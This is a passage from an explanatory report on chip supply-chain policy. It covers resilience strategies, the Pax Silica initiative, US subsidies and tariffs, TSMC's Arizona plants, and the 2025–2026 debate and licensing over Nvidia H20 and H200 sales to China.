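A government that keeps its own copy of a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and replacements when those chips wear out. The most advanced chips mostly come from Taiwan. Governments have therefore tried to change where chips come from by subsidising plants at home, taxing imports and signing agreements with friendly countries. How much safer these measures make them depends on the kind of disruption they face.

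### Four aims and three disruptions

Politicians often use "resilience", "diversification", "friend-shoring" and "self-sufficiency" interchangeably. Resilience is the ability of a supply chain to keep working or recover when one part fails. Diversification means buying from several suppliers or places, friend-shoring means moving production to politically aligned countries, and self-sufficiency means meeting a need with domestic production. These three ways of arranging supply each provide resilience against some disruptions but not others. A company can also become more resilient by keeping stockpiles and spare capacity.

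| Arrangement | China blockades Taiwan | An ally changes its policy | One plant burns down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Helps if a supplier outside Taiwan can make the same chip | Helps if the suppliers are in different countries | Helps if the other plants have room for the orders |
| Friend-shoring | Helps only if production leaves Taiwan | Doesn't help, and can make things worse | Helps only if the friend has more than one plant |
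| Self-sufficiency | Helps if every step is at home | Helps if every step is at home | Doesn't help without spare plants |
| Stockpiles and spare capacity | Stockpiles help until they run out, and spare capacity must be elsewhere | Much the same | Often enough by themselves |

Home production protects poorly against fires and storms. In February 2021 a winter storm cut the power in Texas and stopped Samsung's plant in Austin for more than a month. A few weeks later a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan halted production of chips that Japanese carmakers needed. Having a supplier in their own country did not help either plant's domestic customers while it was shut.

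To protect a country against foreign governments, self-sufficiency also has to cover the whole supply chain. An American fab that uses ASML machines depends on Dutch spare parts, and no country today can make an advanced chip without foreign equipment or materials.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched its main friend-shoring project, Pax Silica ("silicon peace"), in December 2025. The State Department runs the project, which covers minerals, energy, chip production, data centres and shipping. Seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. The EU followed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF,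 counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

Washington seems to have picked Pax Silica's members for what they can contribute. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) lists chip factories in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, engineers in India, and energy and investment money in the Gulf. It also notes that members still depend on countries outside the group for many raw materials.

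Taiwan makes most of the chips the initiative is meant to secure, but it has not signed the declaration, probably because most members have no formal diplomatic relations with it. It attends as a "non-signatory participant" (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026). In January it signed a separate statement with the United States endorsing the declaration's principles (Taipei Times, 2026).

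The founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, commits its signatories to little. They "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless saw Pax Silica as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, because it offered access without licensing requirements to countries like India, whose chip supply the earlier rule had rationed.

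On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration (reprinted in full by Tulsa Today): the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agree to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies are those that would give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage", so the definition covers both the transfer of capabilities and the risk of dependence. Critical infrastructure means the ports, networks, energy systems and digital platforms that AI supply chains rely on.

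The ten governments also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on supply chains and one on security. They plan to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The text does not oblige members to restrict exports or to share chips with one another in a shortage, and it sets no deadlines or penalties.

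A day after the signing, BIS released its remote-access rule, with the new licence requirements for Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. This is a clear case of an ally changing its policy, and Pax Silica membership exempted neither country. The rule broke no promise, however, since the signatories had endorsed cooperation on enforcing one another's technology controls.

The initiative's funding is small and uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, a tiny fraction of the price of one leading-edge fab. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, to speed trusted shipments through customs. The project's public listing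 gave its total funding as $0, and Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award by mid-November.

China objects to the whole arrangement. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the AI supply chain.

Pax Silica faces some opposition inside its member countries. The Philippines, which joined in April, plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila, and farmers' groups fear losing land to it. The head of the Philippine agency in charge said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for its staff. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity.

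### Taiwan's supply chain without China

Taiwanese officials call their version of friend-shoring the "non-red supply chain", meaning one that doesn't rely on China. The phrase spread in the mid-2020s, and officials apply it to drones and electronics as well as chips. Most of its advocates want alternative sources for important goods and accept that China will stay in many supply chains.

Buying from trusted suppliers instead of China would protect buyers against a Chinese export ban like the one on gallium. It would not help them in a blockade of Taiwan, and might leave them worse off, because Taiwan would supply even more of what they buy.

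Taiwan has a reason to want advanced chipmaking to stay concentrated on the island. According to the "silicon shield" argument, so many countries need Taiwan's chips that China would hesitate to attack and the United States would be more likely to defend the island. If that is right, every fab that moves to Arizona reduces the damage a blockade would do but makes one slightly more likely. No one knows how large this effect is. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, so chips are unlikely to be decisive either way.

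### American subsidies and the stake in Intel

The CHIPS Act supports American plants through grants, loans and a tax credit. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants towards its first $65 billion of investment in Arizona, or about 10%. The tax credit, which is worth more to most firms, began at 25% of what a company spends on a plant and its equipment. Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. The credit has no overall cap, so its cost to the government rises with every new plant.

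*A New Economic Security Consensus?* (Duchâtel and Sel, 2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association counts more than 140 projects begun since the act, worth over €540 billion. The paper puts total American state support at close to €100 billion. The association lobbied for the subsidies, and its count includes plants that companies would have built anyway to meet demand for AI chips. Duchâtel and Sel credit a mix of subsidies, tariffs and strong demand with making American production profitable, but nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

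In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in federal awards still owed to Intel into about 433 million new shares, a stake of just under 10%. The government has no seat on Intel's board, but it can buy another 5% if the company gives up majority control of its foundry business.

That last condition suggests the government was paying to keep Intel in the business of making advanced chips. TSMC's Arizona plants would keep running during a blockade of Taiwan, at least for a while, but TSMC is Taiwanese and develops its new processes in Taiwan. Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge processors in its own fabs, so supporting it also guards against a change of policy by the Taiwanese or South Korean government. The drawback is that the government now profits when Intel wins orders away from TSMC and Samsung, while also subsidising those companies' American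 plants.

### The tariff and its exemption

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. BIS investigated chip imports under this law and concluded that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The president then imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips from 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026).

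The US semiconductor tariff applies to very few imports. It covers processors within set ranges of speed and memory bandwidth, chiefly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Supply Chain Dive. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exempt uses, including research, repairs, consumer electronics and American data centres. The tariff therefore falls mostly on chips that enter the United States on their way to another country, such as the H200s bound for China.

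Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the United States almost untaxed in the first half of 2026 because of the data-centre exemption. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of that exemption by 1 July but had not published it by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the biggest buyers of AI chips, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association has an obvious interest in a high estimate, but a 25% tax on imports of that size would still be expensive, and buyers have few American chips to switch to.

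The administration has also planned a second round of tariffs, with exemptions that depend on how much a company produces in the United States. The model for this is the deal the administration struck with Taiwan in January.

### The Taiwan quota, worked through

Under that deal, a Taiwanese company building an American plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Once the plant is finished, the multiple falls to 1.5. The company pays a reduced rate on imports above the quota, according to Baker McKenzie.

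Suppose a company builds a plant for 240,000 wafers a year and sells American customers 700,000 wafers a year throughout.

| Wafers a year | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the new plant | 0 | 240,000 |
| Imported tariff-free | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Imported at the reduced rate | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The quota falls by the number of wafers the new plant produces, so American customers get 600,000 untaxed wafers a year both before and after the plant is completed. After completion, 40% of those wafers are American-made. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has claimed that Taiwan agreed to move as much as 40% of its chip capacity to the United States, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. The quota doesn't require that, because it doesn't cover the chips Taiwan sells to the rest of the world.

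The quota's value depends on the tariff. If every imported wafer sold for $20,000 and the manufacturer bore the full 25% tariff, a company with no American plant would owe $5,000 on each of 700,000 wafers, or $3.5 billion a year. With the plant it would owe at most $0.5 billion. If a wafer costs $14,000 to make in Taiwan, as in the earlier fab illustration, production costs 10% higher in America would add $336 million a year, and costs 50% higher would add $1.68 billion. The plant would be worth building in both cases, because it would save at least $3 billion a year in tariffs.

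Under today's exemptions, the same company would save almost nothing and still have the higher costs. The deal's incentive to build therefore depends on a tariff that Washington has mostly not imposed. The deal also gives companies a mild reason to build slowly, since they get the larger quota before they bear the extra production costs. The Commerce Department's power to approve the construction period limits this incentive to delay.

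Taiwan promised $250 billion of corporate investment and $250 billion in credit guarantees. Duchâtel and Sel add similar agreements with Japan ($550 billion) and South Korea ($350 billion) to reach a total of $1.4 trillion "on paper". This total is a poor measure of spending on new chip plants because it includes guarantees, which are not spending, and much of the South Korean money is for shipbuilding.

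### What TSMC makes in Arizona, and at what cost

TSMC first pledged $65 billion to Arizona, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The $265 billion total is meant to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC could slow these plans if demand for AI chips weakened.

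TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024. TSMC designed it for roughly 20,000 wafers a month, between 1% and 2% of the company's total capacity, and said early on that its yields matched those in Taiwan. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. At the time, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of the island would also have stopped the supply of American-made Blackwells. The planned packaging plants in Arizona should remove the need to package in Taiwan, though the memory beside each processor will still come largely from South Korea.

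TSMC said in 2025, when its pledge stood at $165 billion, that Arizona would eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips. Most of the rest would stay in Taiwan. Even a partial move could help a lot. In the formula from Clayton and colleagues, when buyers find it hard to switch, losing a supplier with 90% of a market multiplies the price by 10, while losing one with 70% multiplies it by 3.3.

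Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in Arizona than in Taiwan vary widely. In 2022 TSMC's retired founder, Morris Chang, put the gap at about 50%. In 2025 TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer costs less than 10% more in Arizona. It reasoned that machines account for most of the cost and sell for about the same price everywhere, while heavily automated fabs need little labour. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that year that her company would pay between 5% and 20% extra for chips from Arizona.

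Su's figure is the price a customer pays, while TechInsights' is the cost of processing wafers in a working fab. The gap is much wider for construction, which TSMC's finance chief said in 2023 could cost four or five times as much in America as in Taiwan. TSMC expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross profit margin by two to three percentage points in their early years, and by three to four later. The lower estimates seem more accurate for chips already in production, but they may understate the cost of future plants.

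Even a high estimate of the added cost of American production is small relative to the price of an AI chip. If producing a Blackwell B200 in America raised its whole $6,400 cost by 20%, the extra $1,280 would be about 4% of the chip's lowest reported price. A maker of cheap chips with thin margins could not absorb a 20% increase so easily.

### Korea's objection

Washington wants the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix to build more in the United States, beyond the plants already under way in Texas and Indiana. Korean critics reply that TSMC gains by moving close to its big American customers, while memory makers compete on cost and depend on the scale of very large clusters at home. Moving the whole system, they argue, would mean huge infrastructure spending and higher wages, and American data-centre companies would end up paying more for memory.

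The evidence on scale and learning supports part of this. But demand for AI memory is growing fast, and if the existing Korean plants stay full, a new one in Indiana would reduce Korea's scale only slightly. High-bandwidth memory also sells at a premium over ordinary DRAM, which leaves more room to cover American production costs. Micron plans to invest $200 billion in the United States, with $6.4 billion in direct grants, partly to take high-bandwidth memory business from the two Korean firms.

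Korea has a strong case against moving existing production abroad and a weaker one against adding plants there. Korean officials have another reason to resist, since Seoul is planning a new chip cluster in the country's south-west and would like the companies to invest there.

### The price of full self-sufficiency

Lutnick has said the United States is "going to bring it all over so we become self-sufficient". The best-known estimate of what that would cost comes from the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021). They calculated that building enough capacity for every major region to meet its own needs at every step of the supply chain would take at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%.

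The chip industry paid for this forecast, and it suited the industry, which wanted subsidies for selected plants and continued access to foreign markets. It also covers the whole world, so it overstates what one country would pay. The basic finding is still believable because it follows from fixed costs that every region would have to pay again.

The same study estimated that losing Taiwan's foundries for a year would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. Spread over 20 years, a $1 trillion investment in self-sufficiency comes to $50 billion a year before any extra running costs. By this rough calculation, the investment would pay for itself only if it prevented a loss that would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of happening each year.

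The result changes if the loss is larger. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would cut world output by about 5%, or roughly $5 trillion, in its first year. With a loss that large, a yearly risk of 1% would be enough to justify home production. But much of the estimated damage would come from lost trade and falling financial markets, and home-made chips would prevent only some of it. Cheaper measures, such as a few extra plants outside Taiwan and larger stockpiles, would provide part of the same benefit.

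In 2024 the two organisations forecast that the plants already planned would triple American fab capacity between 2022 and 2032. They expected the US share of world capacity to rise only from 10% to 14%, because other countries are building too. They expected the US share for the most advanced processors to reach 28% by 2032, while Lutnick's goal is 40% by 2028. The forecast came before TSMC's last two pledges and may now be too low, but new fabs take years to build, so those pledges may add little capacity by 2028.

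### Europe's second attempt

The EU adopted its first Chips Act in 2023, aiming to raise its share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors said in 2025 that 11.7% was more likely. That year Intel cancelled what would have been the largest new plant, in Magdeburg, Germany.

In June 2026, the same month it signed Pax Silica, the European Commission proposed a Chips Act 2.0 as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before it becomes law. Duchâtel and Sel, who wrote while the Commission was still drafting the proposal, describe a debate over "European preference", which would reserve public money and large contracts for firms that produce a share of their value in Europe. They favour this preference, along with tax breaks like those in the United States and China and special access for foreign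 companies that invest in Europe, but warn that complicated local-content rules could send investors to the United States.

They also want the EU's planned AI gigafactories to set aside some of their capacity for European-designed chips, so that the chips' designers have a guaranteed first customer. They don't think Europe could or should do without Nvidia altogether.

European leaders now describe American policy as a supply risk. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris in early December that Washington and Beijing had both restricted access to advanced technology in the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). At the same meeting, eight companies, including ASML, Airbus and Siemens, announced joint projects in chip design and computing. The Commission is preparing a fund that could buy stakes in AI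 and chip firms.

Finding customers may be a bigger obstacle than money to building a leading-edge fab in Europe. ASML earns only about 1% of its revenue there, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), because its EUV machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. Europe makes these machines but has very few factories that need them. A new fab would have to win orders from companies that now buy from Taiwan, and most of the big ones are American.

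## The argument for selling restricted chips to a rival

A European fab would struggle to find customers, and China's chipmakers could have the same problem, because most Chinese AI companies would rather buy from Nvidia than from Huawei. Some American officials and executives therefore want to sell China good chips, though not the best ones. They hope these sales will take orders from Huawei and so hold back China's chip industry, which is also the aim of denying China chips.

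### Selling as a security policy

The argument has four premises:

1. Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone. If the United States refuses to sell, the orders go to Huawei and other Chinese makers, which improve with the work.
2. Companies that build on American chips and software find it hard to leave, which gives Washington leverage.
3. The revenue pays for research that keeps American chip designers ahead.
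4. The chips on sale are old enough for the United States to keep its lead in AI.

The worry about Huawei follows from learning by doing, because each order it fills would lower its costs on later ones.

Leaving Nvidia is hard mainly because of CUDA, its platform for programming its chips. A company that moves to Huawei has to rewrite and retest software that already works. The difficulty of switching gives the seller the kind of power that Hirschman called an influence effect.

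Jensen Huang was the most vocal advocate of selling to China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when the policy changed, offered a strategic reason for it. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) writes that Sacks would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than have controls push China to build its own chips. President Trump said that sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

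Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said more vaguely in a BIS press release that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He did not say how much harm to Huawei he expected.

### The case against

Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, wants the United States to stop selling AI chips to China altogether. He argues that any policy allowing the sales would be unenforceable or fail to protect national security. China is short of computing power, so in his view the chips would help its AI companies catch up and would reach its military whatever the buyers promised.

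Other opponents make the same point about scarcity. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that a lack of advanced chips is the main thing stopping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Khawam also reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world within five years at 20% at most, and blamed the shortage of compute. Chinese executives have a reason to complain about shortages, since their government decides how many foreign chips they may import, but they are also well placed to know how serious the shortages are.

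Opponents add that Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington does. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China already pursues self-reliance and limits foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese firms become more capable. If so, selling chips can't create lasting dependence. It gives China compute while its own industry can't supply enough.

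In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The argument for the bill also depends on a shortage of chips, but in the United States. If Nvidia can't fill every order, selling a chip to a buyer in Shanghai makes an American start-up wait longer for one.

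The Senate passed the measure in the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Congress then turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let it block individual sales.

Some supporters of tighter controls have commercial interests of their own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared selling these chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with the Chinese AI developers that Nvidia would like to supply.

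### Does an imported chip add or replace?

Both sides could be right about different markets. In a hypothetical example, a country imports 500,000 chips that its companies prefer to domestic ones.

| Chips a year | Chips are scarce | Chips are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers want | 2,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Home factories can make | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Home chips sold without imports | 400,000 | 600,000 |
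| Home chips sold with imports | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Total supply without imports | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Total supply with imports | 900,000 | 600,000 |

In the scarce market, imports more than double the country's new computing power and take no sales from its own factories, as McGuire would expect. In the plentiful market, imports add no computing power overall and take five-sixths of the domestic factories' sales, as Sacks would hope.

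China looked much more like the scarce market in 2026. By January, its companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, nearly three times Nvidia's stock of 700,000, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes that price to one person familiar with the matter.

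Supporters of sales can reply that the table covers only one year. Chinese firms are deciding now whether to build the factories that will make chips in 2030, and they will invest less if they expect to compete with Nvidia. This is a good reply as long as chip buyers are free to choose their suppliers, but it is much weaker if Beijing can promise its chipmakers customers.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. This effectively stopped sales. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) quotes the government's stated reason, the risk that buyers would use the chip in "a supercomputer in China" or divert it to one. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and parts it had ordered.

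The administration reversed the decision in July. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs a House committee on China, objected that officials were comparing the H20 with the best American chips when they should have compared it with the best chip China could make in volume. The H20 was well ahead of that chip, particularly in memory. The Tom's Hardware article *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that he proposed a moving limit just above China's own capabilities.

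Moolenaar's test fits both arguments better than a fixed limit does. An American chip slightly better than Huawei's would still take orders away from Huawei but would give Chinese companies little they couldn't get at home.

In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, though lawyers questioned whether the deal was legal. That same month Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20, citing security. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that about 700,000 promised chips were sitting idle, many of them unfinished at the packaging company Amkor.

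Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. The government's 15% share of that would be $7.5 million. Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Huang said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. IDC's figure of 55% for all of 2025 presumably reflects chips shipped earlier in the year and weaker products.

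### The H200 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the administration's shift from outright denial to "managed access". Officials hoped to slow China's push for chip independence while keeping Blackwell and newer chips out of its reach.

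The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit the limits.

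An exporter has to meet several other conditions:

- **Volume:** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- **American supply:** The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay any American order or use foundry capacity that American customers need.
- **Use:** The buyer can't be a military or intelligence user, and it must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
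- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States checks a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the licence allows.

The condition on American supply resembles the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had just dropped. Under the rule, though, the exporter itself certifies that it meets the condition, and BIS decides how closely to check.

The volume cap counts every unit since the product's launch. If, hypothetically, Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could send 600,000 to China at once. After that, the cap would rise only as Americans bought more H200s, and they will buy fewer as they move to newer chips. The cap therefore works more like a single large allowance than a yearly quota. Khawam cites an estimate that it would let China obtain nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected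 to make in 2026.

The rule covers only chips exported from the United States, and shipments from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring each chip to America before sending it to China. The chip then incurs the 25% tariff that Trump imposed in a separate proclamation the day before the rule took effect, as Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy* (2026) explains.

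Laboratory tests can confirm a chip's speed but not who will use it. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that the certifications faced "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can transfer the chips to someone else once they reach China.

### What Washington approved

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast released the House Foreign Affairs Committee's records of the licences. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approved total is about six times the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, and almost matches the estimate of what the cap allows.

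Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives some of the largest approvals:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | About 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | About 75,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None |

Alibaba had asked for about 950,000. BIS also approved 43,000 chips for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

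Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 31% of the approved chips, are on a Pentagon list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military. McGuire called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* notes that only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, soon withdrawn them, and added them again in June. Tencent's 150,000 chips, 17% of the total, are the clearest problem for BIS, since its rule was supposed to keep these chips from military users.

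### What Beijing let in

The same week BIS published its rule, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H200 unless necessary and told customs agents not to let it into the country. They didn't define "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests they left the word vague so they could loosen the policy later. Beijing had also considered requiring each H200 buyer to also buy a set proportion of Chinese chips.

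Beijing eased its policy in July. It planned to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they justified each request, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government wanted them to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models.

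The two governments were now screening the same sale, each with its own conditions:

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | BIS, for each licence | The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, for each purchase |
| How many | Half the volume sold to American customers | Reportedly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| What the buyer must show | That no military user will have access | That a Chinese chip won't do |
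| How the rules favour home firms | American customers come first | Chinese chips come first for running models |

In mid-July Kessler told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. Most of the chips their American licences covered had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

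By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited by CNA. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from licensed products of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. The 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong would be worth $16 billion at the same price. Nvidia had therefore probably not counted most of them as sold, unless the 600,000 figure is too high.

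On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast, according to Financial Express (2026). She gave no reason. Huang had just resigned over the Megaspeed affair, and BIS had tightened its rules the day before. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that Beijing had largely refused deliveries before the halt. Nvidia may therefore have given up little by stopping.

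### Which premises the episode tested

The claim that sales keep China dependent has held up worst. It depends on Chinese companies choosing their own suppliers, but in 2026 their government chose for them. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that Sacks himself said China was "rejecting" the H200. Washington can't gain leverage by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing won't let in.

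Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, however. They paid high prices for them on the unofficial market, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, for over $35 billion. Sacks was right that Chinese developers prefer American chips, but he seems to have underestimated how far Beijing would override that preference.

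How much Beijing's refusal shows depends on its motives. McGuire thought in early 2026 that the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The stockpile was still in Hong Kong ten months later, which weakens that explanation without ruling it out. If Beijing was mainly protecting Huawei, it apparently agreed with Sacks that imports would take orders away from Chinese chipmakers.

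Beijing's quota also lets it treat training and running models, the two columns of the invented table, differently. It admitted H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest and imports add most to total supply. It reserved the work of running models, where imports would have replaced more domestic sales, for Chinese chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that limited purchases give China time to move to its own chips (FDD, 2026). Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said much the same in January, when he told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

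The claim that refusing to sell builds up a competitor is harder to judge. Beijing steered its companies away from Nvidia in August 2025, a month after Washington allowed sales of the H20, and again in January 2026, as Washington approved a much better chip. This suggests that Beijing wanted to replace American chips whether or not Washington allowed sales. But by then China had been under American chip controls for three years, and the April 2025 ban had shown that supplies could stop suddenly. Beijing might have chosen a different policy if sales had been steady from 2022 onwards.

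The claim about research funding looks weak for Nvidia at its present size. It earned $65.3 billion in profit on $115.8 billion of revenue in the October quarter, with almost nothing from China. Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which would be a large gain, but Nvidia's research doesn't depend on it. While TSMC's packaging lines are full, some sales to China would only replace sales to other customers. A smaller designer such as AMD might have more use for the extra money.

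Too few chips have reached China to show whether selling older ones preserves the American lead, or how much a large sale would help China's AI companies. That could still change. If Chinese buyers already own the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Nvidia's halt won't keep those chips out of China, and Beijing could let in more chips at once than Chinese factories were expected to make in all of 2026.

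## How firms respond

Nvidia could stop selling H200s to China in November 2026 without losing much, because customers elsewhere already wanted more chips than it could deliver. Most companies don't have that much excess demand, so they have to rethink whom they buy from, whom they sell to and where they build, and many also try to change the rules.

### What buyers and sellers now have to check

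A buyer concerned only with efficiency compares price, quality and delivery time. Because of law and politics, buyers also consider who owns the supplier, where its parts come from, and which governments could block the next shipment. For instance, the operator of an important Chinese data centre can't simply pick the cheapest memory chip, because in 2023 Beijing banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure.

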